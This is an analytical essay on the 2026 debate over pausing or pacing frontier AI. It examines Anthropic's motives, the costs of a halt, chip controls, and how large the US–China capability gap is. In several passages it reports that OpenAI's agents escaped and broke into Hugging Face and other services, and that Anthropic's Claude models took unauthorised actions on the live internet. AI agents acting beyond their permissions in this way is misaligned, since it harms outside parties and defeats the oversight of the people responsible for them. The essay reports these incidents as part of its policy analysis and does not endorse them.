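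None of these measures is a halt, and the paper calls for democracies to adopt AI faster. But three weeks later Anthropic called for a way to pause development jointly, and Amodei's later essays combine pacing at home with chip controls abroad. A small calculation shows how the two fit together. A follower that is two doublings behind and doubles its capability every four months trails by eight months. If export controls cause a chip shortage that stretches its doubling time to eight months, the same gap becomes a lead of sixteen months, which is within Anthropic's range. The leader could then slow its own doubling time from four months to eight without narrowing the capability gap, provided the controls work as well as Anthropic hopes. Miller doubts that they do, arguing that the 2022 controls prompted Beijing to invest billions in its own chip industry. Anthropic replies that China's large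 chip programmes began years before the controls and have not closed the gap.

Anthropic openly defends the aim of keeping democracies ahead. It fears that an authoritarian government with the best AI could repress its people on a new scale and gain a military advantage. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips among its members and denies them to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met its standards, and their incentive to do so would steadily grow.

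The law firm Mishcon de Reya objects that this reasoning treats powerful AI as dangerous only in the wrong state's hands. That may be sound American policy, it writes, but "it is not a safety argument". The firm also finds complaints about distillation odd from a sector that has faced lawsuits for training on allegedly pirated books. The first objection is only partly right, because Anthropic also gives a safety reason. In a close race, companies and governments feel pressure to skip precautions, so a large lead could allow more care. The paper adds that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. However, this reason supports a lead only if the leader uses some of it to slow down, rather than to race further ahead.

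Anthropic also says that talks with China on safety are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage. The weaker side may disagree. Fudan University's analysis of the June call relayed Holger Mueller's question about Anthropic's motives, so the lock-in suspicion has reached Chinese readers of the proposal. The Chinese government had already made a broader objection in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and the use of technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to disrupt supply chains. A coalition that withholds chips from outsiders comes close to that description.

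According to Anthropic's paper, executives at leading Chinese laboratories worry that a shortage of compute will leave them further behind, while officials and state media call the controls futile, perhaps to influence American policy. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, one Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. Anthropic chose these remarks, and they are about chips and capabilities rather than slowing down. Still, people who already believe they are behind and short of chips have an obvious reason to suspect that an American proposal for a joint halt would keep them behind. Beijing might accept one anyway if it feared the technology enough or expected to fall even further behind without an agreement.

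### What Amodei's answer covers

Amodei is right that the pacing rule he describes would leave challengers free. If only the best models must slow down, a close follower keeps its speed and the gap narrows, so the charge that the rule locks in the leaders' advantage fails for that follower. A new entrant would not be affected until it approached the frontier. However, the rule is then open to the charge that it helps those behind catch up.

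Such a rule still protects the leader in one way. A follower can catch up, but the limit then constrains it too, so it may never get the chance to overtake. How much this matters depends on how fast the limit rises. A fixed limit would end the contest for first place, whereas a slowly rising one would mainly stop a brilliant newcomer from leaping ahead.

The promise also depends on how the rules are written. "Pacing the Frontier", as Mowshowitz reproduces it, calls for tools for pacing but does not specify whom they should bind. Amodei was describing the version that Anthropic prefers, and legislators may write a different one. In October Sacks wrote that a bill drafted by Anthropic was circulating in Congress and would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his objection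 that this threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He allowed that some of the ideas could be reasonable if the bill covered only true frontier companies.

Sacks and Amodei are therefore closer on scope than their quarrel suggests, and the level of the compute threshold matters more than the principle. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 7 million hours to perform 10²⁵ operations. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, the computation would cost about $14 million, before salaries and failed attempts. A well-funded start-up can afford that, and each new generation of chips makes it cheaper. As the leading models use more compute, a fixed threshold falls further below them and eventually covers the firms it was meant to exempt. Congress could prevent this by tying the threshold to the best existing models or by adding a revenue threshold like the one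 in SB 53.

Anthropic also supports a crackdown on distillation and tighter chip controls, which would constrain some of those who are catching up. By Amodei's own account, distillation lets Chinese laboratories build much better models than their chips would otherwise allow and brings them within a few months of the American frontier. A successful crackdown would remove one of the cheapest ways to catch up, and tighter chip controls would slow the same laboratories further. Several of them publish their weights, so American start-ups that build on Chinese models would have weaker models to work with. Anthropic defends both measures on grounds of national security, which may justify them, but they would also weaken some of its cheapest competitors.

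Whether safety testing protects the leaders is harder to judge. Anthropic wants it for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and would exempt less capable ones. The leaders would face the tests first and most often, which counts against the charge. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a bill with independent testing every six months and civil penalties, while OpenAI endorsed a milder one, so the leaders do not agree that strict rules would serve them. But a follower would come under the tests as it became a serious rival, with less revenue to pay for them. An open-weight developer would also find it harder to fix a model that failed. If testers found a dangerous ability in a closed model, its maker could add monitoring, restrict who may use it and try again. The open-weight developer would have to remove the ability in a way that no later user could undo, or leave the model unreleased.

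## Whether the caller's interest discredits the call

Whether a laboratory would gain from a halt, whether it calls for one because of that gain, and whether the proposal is sound are separate questions. Critics who make either charge often conflate them, concluding that nobody should heed the laboratory's call because the laboratory would gain.

Suppose a maker of smoke alarms asks a city to require an alarm in every flat. The founder may want the sales, or may have started the company after losing a relative in a fire. The company would gain the same sales either way, so the city cannot infer the motive from the gain. Neither motive affects how many lives the rule would save or what it would cost, and the city can work those out from fire records and from tests that the company did not run.

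The company's interest becomes fair evidence when the city has to take its word. If only the company has inspected the wiring in the flats, and it will not publish its findings, officials should ask whether it would have raised the alarm without that interest.

This example uses invented numbers to show how much the caller's interest matters. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a laboratory believes its own warning. A laboratory that believed the warning would issue it with a probability of 80%, whether it expected to profit or lose. One that did not believe it would issue it with a probability of 60% if it expected to profit, but only 10% if it expected to lose. By Bayes' rule, the warning raises the chance that the laboratory is sincere to 57% if it expected to profit (80/140) and to 89% if it expected to lose (80/90). A warning from a laboratory that expects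 to profit is therefore weak evidence of sincerity. It would be evidence of insincerity only if insincere laboratories were more likely than sincere ones to issue it.

Outsiders rely on what the laboratories tell them for much of what they know about unreleased models. Anthropic supported its June call with internal data. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic：高昂的计算成本是推动IPO的主因* (2026) reports that some observers see the company's warnings about its own products as marketing, because calling a model too dangerous to release implies that it is powerful. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, saw the June essay as a mix of self-examination, marketing and genuine judgement about where AI was heading.

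Since then, others have also given evidence. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was a victim of OpenAI's escaped agents. The UK AI Security Institute reported separately that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. This evidence supports the claim that the companies cannot fully control their agents, but it gives much less support to the claim that AI will soon build its own successors, for which outsiders still rely heavily on the companies' figures.

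### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the American economist Bruce Yandle described a coalition he called "bootleggers and Baptists". Some southern states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable public reason to vote for the law, while the bootleggers could support the same politicians quietly. Yandle's theory helps explain which rules pass, but it does not imply that the Baptists were insincere or that the ban was bad.

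Safety campaigners are the obvious Baptists in the AI debate, and critics cast the leading laboratories as the bootleggers. One person can be both, since a chief executive may fear the technology and own shares in the company, so it is more useful to look at the terms on which the two groups would disagree. Both want liquor shops shut on Sunday, but Baptists also want the police to raid illegal sellers, while bootleggers want those sellers left alone.

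Anthropic has accepted some terms that a bootlegger would leave out. In September David Sacks complained that the laboratories were offering safety in exchange for exemptions from antitrust law or liability, which he said felt like bargaining, according to a Bloomberg interview relayed in 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026). Amodei's November outline, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, rejects the exchange on liability. Under the outline, complying with a new law would not protect a company from lawsuits, and states could pass stricter laws. Amodei's earlier request for help with antitrust law is closer to what a bootlegger would want.

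People with no stake in Anthropic often want stronger limits on AI development than it proposes. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argued that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory. The campaigners' support for slowing down therefore lends credibility to the general aim, but much less to Anthropic's version of it.

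Opponents of a pause can have an interest too. Jensen Huang played down the risks of AI in September, and a halt could leave Nvidia with unsold chips. Anyone who ignores Amodei because Anthropic might gain from a pause should ignore Huang too, and would then have to judge the arguments on their merits.

### What the signatories stood to lose

The 2023 letter was signed by people with a competitor to OpenAI, including Musk, and by academics with no commercial model to sell, such as Yoshua Bengio. Academics can have an interest too, because public alarm can bring safety researchers grants and attention. But those benefits don't depend on which company is ahead, so a wish to help a company catch up or to protect the leader doesn't explain why the academics signed.

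The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026 are a harder case. Many of them own shares in their employers, and a halt that slowed revenue growth would make those shares worth less, so they seem to have signed against their own financial interest. But a critic who believes a halt would protect the leading companies' profits will reply that the shares would rise. Whether signing was a sacrifice depends on whether the lock-in charge is true, so the signatures can't help settle that charge.

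Signing was also fairly safe. According to Axios, Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the petition's language. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it. Most of those who signed at Anthropic and OpenAI were therefore agreeing with their superiors. Jacob Coxon, who spoke at the November protest, resigned over safety from Anthropic, one of the most valuable companies in the world. His resignation is stronger evidence of sincerity than a signature, but it is not stronger evidence that he is right.

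### The challenge to slow down alone

Economists call an act like Coxon's a costly signal. Such an act is informative if an insincere person would not find it worth doing. For a laboratory, let c be the cost of slowing down, B the benefit of appearing responsible, and s the value that a sincere laboratory places on the safety it gains. An insincere laboratory slows down only if B is greater than c, and a sincere one if B + s is greater than c. The act therefore separates them only when

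B < c < B + s.

Both kinds of laboratory will take a step that costs less than B, and neither will take one that costs more than B + s, so we can't tell which kind a laboratory is from its refusal to take the more expensive step.

Sacks invited such a signal in September when he challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for anything in return. He told Bloomberg that making their products safe was a basic duty. He also told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic", so he was testing the companies' sincerity more than proposing a remedy for a danger he believed in.

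The laboratories answer that a company that stops alone only falls behind its rivals. In the formula, a long stop by one company has a very high c, because customers and staff may leave, and a low s, because its rivals build the dangerous models anyway. A sincere laboratory would therefore refuse for the same reasons as an insincere one. The two leaders could raise s by stopping together, but Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent that.

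Some safety advocates think this answer puts s too low. They want laboratories to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", because they think a leader's decision to stop would alarm governments and the public into acting. The essayist Scott Alexander has argued against the idea, and Mowshowitz and the software developer Vitalik Buterin have criticised his argument. Either way, the answer is a much weaker excuse for refusing a short stop that would leave the company in front, and a sincere leader should be willing to make such a stop.

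### What OpenAI and Anthropic did

Both companies have slowed some of their work. OpenAI did so first, after its agents broke into Hugging Face and other services. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for its latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, but smaller runs, other research and product work continued.

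OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that experts put the computing cost of investigating the break-in at $4 million to $15 million. Investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion.

The two-week pause is weak evidence that OpenAI is sincere. A company that cared only about profit would also stop to repair its systems after they attacked strangers, if only to avoid lawsuits. OpenAI's safety framework also committed it to pausing once a model reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, and in August the company judged that its Astra model might have reached that level. Keeping an expensive promise is some evidence of sincerity, but GPT-6 Astra was on sale by September. The increase in monitoring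 costs is better evidence, because OpenAI will keep paying them after the public has forgotten the incident.

Anthropic had made a similar partial pause. After its own agents took unauthorised actions, it stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. It had resumed most of this work by 1 September, when Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported of the two companies that "neither is stopping". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that these pauses were a good first step but that the field needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

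The steps that Amodei announced on 30 November were different because, by his account, no incident had forced them. Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's pretraining (the long first stage of training) by at least six weeks, to January. It also adopted a 14-day waiting period for each new frontier model, much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require. It began moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work, and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

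In the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because other research continues, and the run that starts in January can use whatever the researchers have learned in the meantime. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the coming acceleration in AI research, Lifland expects this would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The wait has more effect than the pretraining delay because it recurs with every new model and slows the work that produces the next one.

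Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, was far less impressed. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumed that six more generations of Claude remain before people lose control, and that no progress happens during each wait. Even then, the promise would delay that loss by 6 × 14 = 84 days. His main objection is that Anthropic will not wait longer unless its competitors do too. He holds that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, unconditionally. His conclusion depends on how likely he thinks the disaster is, and on whether a rival would take Anthropic's place.

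The estimates of delay do not measure how much the steps could hurt Anthropic's business. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei pointed out that six weeks is a lot when American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If a competitor releases a better model during those weeks, Anthropic could lose customers even though the steps delay dangerous capabilities by only three days. A step can therefore hurt Anthropic enough to suggest sincerity and still add little safety.

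It is uncertain whether Anthropic gave up enough by taking these steps to show that it was sincere. In November, protesters were at its door and former allies were denouncing it, so looking responsible was unusually valuable, and even an insincere company would have had reason to do something visible. Amodei calls the waiting period an experiment, which makes it easy to abandon. Outsiders also cannot see which model a researcher is using, so Anthropic could secretly break its promise, and making the promise does not show sincerity. The embedded evaluators whom Anthropic has begun to admit could check whether it keeps the promise, if they have enough access and report what they find.

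Moving senior staff away from building models is harder to explain as publicity, because the company needs them to compete. Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, sometimes does not, and sometimes is forced to act by pressures that are not obvious.

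### The share sale

Anthropic's preparations for going public made its motives look more doubtful. It confidentially filed for a listing only days before it called in June for a way to pause AI development. On the day of that call, its president, Daniela Amodei, told a Bloomberg conference that public markets were well suited to financing something as expensive as training AI models. *Anthropic veut ralentir l'IA* (2026), published by the small French site Le Recul, noted similar timing in September, when Dario Amodei asked the industry to slow down about a month before the company hoped to make the largest share sale in history.

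A warning that AI is becoming dangerously powerful may attract investors, but a promise to slow down may deter them, so the calls may not have helped the sale. An honest company that expected to slow down would also want to tell investors before taking their money. Randall (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* that Altman backed the September call while describing a listing of his own company as "ill-advised". A share sale planned for the following month cannot explain his support, though he may have had other interests.

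The order of events in November gives critics a better argument. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on the 19th, after a sale that raised $81 billion. The company announced the delay eleven days later. Investors already knew that Amodei favoured pacing, but the delay itself came too late to reduce what Anthropic received for the shares.

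When it came, the price went up. Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher on 30 November and closed up 15.86%, by the figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). If the announcement caused the rise, slowing down cost shareholders nothing that day, and an insincere company would gladly have done it. But several other things could have moved the price:

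- 金融界's *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026) reported market rumours that Anthropic's November revenue had beaten expectations.
- Reuters reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and the shares of several cybersecurity companies rose by between 8% and 12%.
- The whole market was rising, with the Nasdaq index up 1.45%.
- Bargain hunters may have been buying after the shares fell below their offer price of $83 the week before, a possibility raised by 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*.

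The shares had also risen by 10.98% on the previous trading day, before the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). Large daily movements were evidently common for the company, which had been listed for less than two weeks, so a single day's movement cannot show how much one essay affected the price.

Even if the share price had responded only to the delay, it would not show why Amodei acted. It would reflect what investors thought once they knew about the delay, but his motive depends on what he expected beforehand and whether he would have gone ahead with the delay if he had expected the shares to fall. Investors may have welcomed a lower risk of a disastrous accident, which would benefit a sincere company as much as a cynical one. They may also have inferred that a company willing to wait six weeks must be comfortably ahead.

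## What happens to a lead when development stops

Who gains from a halt depends on how far apart the parties are, how fast each progresses during the halt, and what each has ready when it ends. A company's motive for proposing the halt does not determine this. An example with invented numbers helps to separate these effects.

### A worked example

Suppose a single score measures how capable a model is. The leader has 600 points, the follower has 540, and both gain 10 points a month. The capability gap is 60 points, and the time lead is six months, because the follower would need that long to reach 600. After six months under various rules, their scores would be as follows.

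| Rule for six months | Leader | Follower | Capability gap | Time lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 660 | 600 | 60 | 6 months |
| The leader alone stops | 600 | 600 | 0 | none |
| Both stop (a standstill) | 600 | 540 | 60 | 6 months, once both resume |
| A ceiling at 600 | 600 | 600 | 0 | none |
| Both run at half speed | 630 | 570 | 60 | 12 months, while the rule lasts |

The one-sided stop and the ceiling have the same result for the first six months, although only the ceiling binds everyone. From the seventh month, the follower could overtake a leader that was still the only one stopped, but it could not go above the ceiling.

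If both parties slow to half speed, the follower still trails by 60 points, but at 5 points a month it needs a year to cover them instead of six months. The lead has doubled in time but not changed in points, so critics who say the slowdown extended the lead and defenders who say it left the gap alone are both right. The lead shrinks back to six months once both parties return to full speed. Until then, the leader can sell the better model for longer before a rival matches it, though its own next improvement also takes twice as long to arrive.

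### When the follower copies the leader

Under a ceiling, how long the lead lasts depends on how fast the follower advances. A follower 60 points below the ceiling reaches it in four months at 15 points a month, but needs twelve months at 5 points a month. It might advance at the faster rate because its government invests heavily or because it hires the leader's frustrated researchers. It might slow to 5 points a month if it had relied on copying the leader, which no longer produces anything new to copy.

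A constant 5 a month is a crude picture of copying, which slows only as the follower nears the leader's level. Suppose instead that the yield from copying falls in proportion to what is left to copy. Let T₀ be the time lead when the leader stops, and s the share of the follower's earlier progress that came from its own work. The follower then draws level after

T = T₀ × ln(1/s) / (1 − s) months.

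If the lead is six months, a follower that did half of its own work needs a little over eight months to catch up, and one that did only a fifth needs twelve. A follower that only copied keeps getting closer but never fully catches up.

The second of these followers takes as long to catch up as the one that gains a steady 5 points a month, but it closes more of the gap early. After six months it has closed 41 of the 60 points, compared with 30 for the steady follower, and it takes another six months to close the last 19. A short pause therefore helps a copier more than its long catch-up time suggests.

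A thief who takes the parameters of the leader's model closes the whole gap at once. Suppose the leader advances from 600 to 660 in six months while the follower reaches 600 and then steals the new model. Both are now at 660. If the leader had instead stayed at 600 for those six months and secured its systems, a follower advancing at 5 a month would have reached 570. The leader would resume with a 30-point lead, which is three months of progress when both advance at 10 a month.

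### If AI speeds up its own development

So far both parties have advanced at a steady rate. Now suppose that models above 600 points do so much of the research that monthly gains double every three months, and that the follower takes the same path six months later. The lead stays at six months, but the gap in points grows from 60 now to about 130 in six months and about 520 in a year.

A stop just before the acceleration then reduces the leader's lead in points far more than the same stop would have a year earlier. If the leader alone waits for three months at 600, its time lead falls from six months to three, as it would have before, but a year from now it would be ahead by about 170 points instead of 520. A six-month ceiling at 600 would eliminate the lead, because both parties would start the acceleration together. A standstill would preserve the order if nobody cheated, but the temptation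 to cheat would be greatest at this point.

The assumption that the follower takes the same path may favour the follower. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that leading companies can run more copies of the best models on their own research. It described the benefit as perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. The capability gap could then widen even if the ratio of the leader's chips to the follower's stayed the same. The follower would then take longer than six months to repeat the leader's next steps, and a ceiling would help it more.

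### Chips that pile up during a halt

During a ban on training, chips would keep piling up and methods would keep improving. The blogger felipecalerof argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that this build-up, usually called an overhang, would make progress "snap back" after a short pause. Companies could afford much larger training runs than before and would get more from each one. Progress would not fully catch up to where it would have been without the pause, but it would be faster for a while. If that faster progress came when safety research was most useful, the pause would have left less time for that research.

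Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that additions to the world's AI computing capacity double every nine months. If growth has been steady for some time, total capacity doubles about as fast, so it would be roughly twice as large at the end of a nine-month pause in training as at the start. They also report that 72% of the compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. If both shares held, the United States would still have about seven times as much compute as China after the pause, but the absolute difference would have doubled. Investors might order fewer chips during a pause, though laboratories could still use them to serve customers.

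In the worked example, a standstill changes the race if both sides have more chips when it ends. If both resume at 20 points a month instead of 10, the gap stays at 60 points, but the follower reaches the leader's restarting point in three months rather than six. If only the leader doubles its speed, the gap grows by 10 points a month. If only the follower does, it catches up six months after the standstill ends. A party that is short of chips therefore has a reason to want a long standstill if it expects its supply to grow faster than the leader's. Otherwise, it has a reason to refuse one.

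Companies can also stockpile training data. AI Futures Project suggests that the US government could impose a quick pause by requiring companies to spend all their compute on serving outside customers, leaving none for training. It warns that companies might generate training data for use after the pause, and that their staff would keep making models cheaper to run.

The group worries more about stockpiles under an international agreement, which could last for years and leave a great deal of compute not being used to build better models. It calls this compute "dry tinder" because progress could be extremely fast if the agreement collapsed. It has therefore proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" between the parties, though it considers this less important for a halt in one country. An overhang also weakens the rule while it is still in force. As felipecalerof observes, reaching the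 ceiling becomes cheaper every year, so more countries and smaller groups can break through it, and each would gain more by doing so.

### How both charges can be true of one halt

The example can also include a third developer, which has no model of its own but can download an open-weight model that scores 480 points and improve it by 15 points a month. Without a halt, it gains 5 points a month on both rivals and would catch the follower in a year and the leader in two.

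Suppose the government caps models at 600 and requires a licence to train any model above 500. The leader and the follower can afford the licence, but the entrant cannot. The follower reaches 600 after six months and catches up with the leader. The entrant reaches 500 in about six weeks and stays there.

The halt wiped out the leader's lead, and it also protects the companies in front from the entrant, so the leader and the entrant both have grounds to complain. The follower does best, because it draws level with the leader and avoids being overtaken by the entrant within a year. The entrant would have caught the leader in two years and now never will. Scores alone could hide this loss, because the entrant's capability gap to the leader has shrunk from 120 points to 100.

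Each part of the rule causes a different effect. If the rule had set only the ceiling, the entrant could have reached 600 in eight months. The licence alone would have shut out the entrant and left the leader its six months. A legislator could therefore address one of the complaints by changing one part and keeping the other.

### How far behind the followers are

Real models have no single agreed score, and most published figures for the gap count the time since a leader first reached the follower's present level. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap this way for open-weight models, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that allows comparisons over time. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the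 best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

Even this simple measure depends on the date one chooses. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it will keep growing by a day every day, as it has since then, until a better open-weight model appears. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October. The lag was only 52 days if that date is used instead.

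The choice of test makes a bigger difference. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, examined DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model looked about two months behind the American frontier on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) puts it eight months behind. The centre had fixed its list of tests in advance, and two of them used non-public questions. It also scored models on a capability scale where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about twelve times as high.

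Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K3 shows the same spread. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated that in July Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind on Artificial Analysis' main index, which gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems. It was a little over five months behind on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests and adjusts for their difficulty.

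*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, which may explain part of the difference.

Followers tend to be further behind in the skills that worry governments most. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, puts the best open-weight model of mid-October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. In July, British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 an overall score of 32.2% for its ability to carry out cyberattacks, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Trailing models can still be dangerous. In an Epoch AI experiment, GLM-5.3 turned published security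 fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 per version attacked.

All these figures compare models that the public can use, and leaders often have better unreleased ones. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. The public got a model of similar strength, Fable 5, only on 9 June. A follower that matched Fable 5 that day would have looked level with Anthropic but been more than three months behind. scaling01 suspects that American laboratories held back their strongest models in the summer because the legal position was unclear, and that this made the Chinese laboratories seem closer than they were.

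Anthropic's policy paper observes that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models proprietary, so the lag of open-weight models may also come to overstate how far behind China is.

### Whether the gap is closing

Epoch AI found, in data up to December 2025, that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Reports from 2026 describe the gap narrowing rapidly. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) relays a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which the difference in performance averaged 10% to 15% over a year, then fell to 9% in May and 6% in June. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of around 3%. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile" in an interview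 for *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026).

The gap between two models' test scores can shrink even when the follower isn't catching up, because no model can score above 100% and scores bunch together as a test becomes too easy. Suppose the leader goes from 80% to 95% and the follower from 70% to 92%. The gap falls from 10 points to 3, but the leader's odds of solving a question are about 1.7 times the follower's both before and after.

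The gap is less regular when measured in months. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were about three months behind in October 2025 and about four months behind between January and May 2026. Single releases greatly change the figure. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, nearly ten months behind, whereas Raschka puts DeepSeek-R1, released the following month, 130 days behind. A trend line slopes steeply downwards if it starts at V3 but is nearly flat if it starts at R1.

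*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's later figure of six to seven months comes from different tests, so it does not show that the gap has widened again.

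The forecasts disagree even more. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would pass American ones on Artificial Analysis' index in late 2027 but never catch up on Epoch AI's. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. On balance, the best Chinese models were closer to the public frontier on popular tests in autumn 2026 than a year earlier, but the evidence for lasting convergence is much weaker on broader or unpublished tests.

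### How long China would need if the United States stopped

If only the leader halts, the relevant measure of its lead is how long the follower would take to catch up, rather than how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. In August 2026, AI Futures Project put the American lead at four to eight months by the latter measure, but estimated that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It judged that a year, used wisely, would substantially reduce the risk of catastrophe.

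The estimated catch-up time is longer than the raw lead because Chinese companies would have few new American models to distil and few new American algorithms to adopt or steal. The formula for a follower that copies implies that Chinese laboratories had been doing about a fifth of the work themselves if the raw lead is six months and catching up would take twelve. The share is about two fifths if the raw lead is eight months, and only about 6% if it is four. The formula is a simplification, but an estimate of a year assumes heavy dependence on American work, especially at the lower end of the group's range.

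AI Futures Project gives the year as a round figure and stresses elsewhere in the essay how uncertain the trailing countries' path would be. Part of the difference between six months and a year may have nothing to do with copying. In July, scaling01 estimated when Chinese laboratories would reach Mythos Preview's score on Epoch AI's index. The trend for China as a whole gave eleven months after Mythos Preview's announcement, and the trends for Moonshot and Z.ai alone gave just under nine. Those laboratories could still copy American models, and the forecast exceeded the backward-looking lag mainly because Chinese models were gaining points more slowly. If that is right, a year would be a cautious estimate, since a halt would slow them further.

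Later results suggest a shorter time. Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale six and a half months after Mythos Preview was announced, and by Raschka's figures it beat Fable 5, which had scored almost the same as Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index. The comparison mixes two indices, and Kimi's makers could learn from American models released in between. Still, it is a reason not to treat nine months or a year as a safe minimum.

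### How much the follower depends on the leader

The best evidence on copying comes from Epoch AI's essay on how laboratories with little compute keep up. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese laboratories MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. A laboratory at such a disadvantage can invent better methods, reproduce the leader's, or train on the outputs of the leader's models.

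Distillation seems to save the most compute. DeepSeek used its R1 model to train smaller models, which needed several times less compute than ordinary training to reach a given score on a hard science test, and at least hundreds of times less on a mathematics test. Across a broad range of skills, the essay estimates that distillation could cut the compute required by several times, though probably not tenfold. Distilling R1 took only about 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process), and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

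If distillation made a laboratory's chips go four times as far, the laboratory would need four times as many chips to make up for losing it. The world's AI computing capacity has been doubling every nine months, so a fourfold increase at that rate would take eighteen months. New methods would shorten the wait and China's chip shortage would lengthen it, so the figure is only a rough sign that AI Futures Project's extra months are possible.

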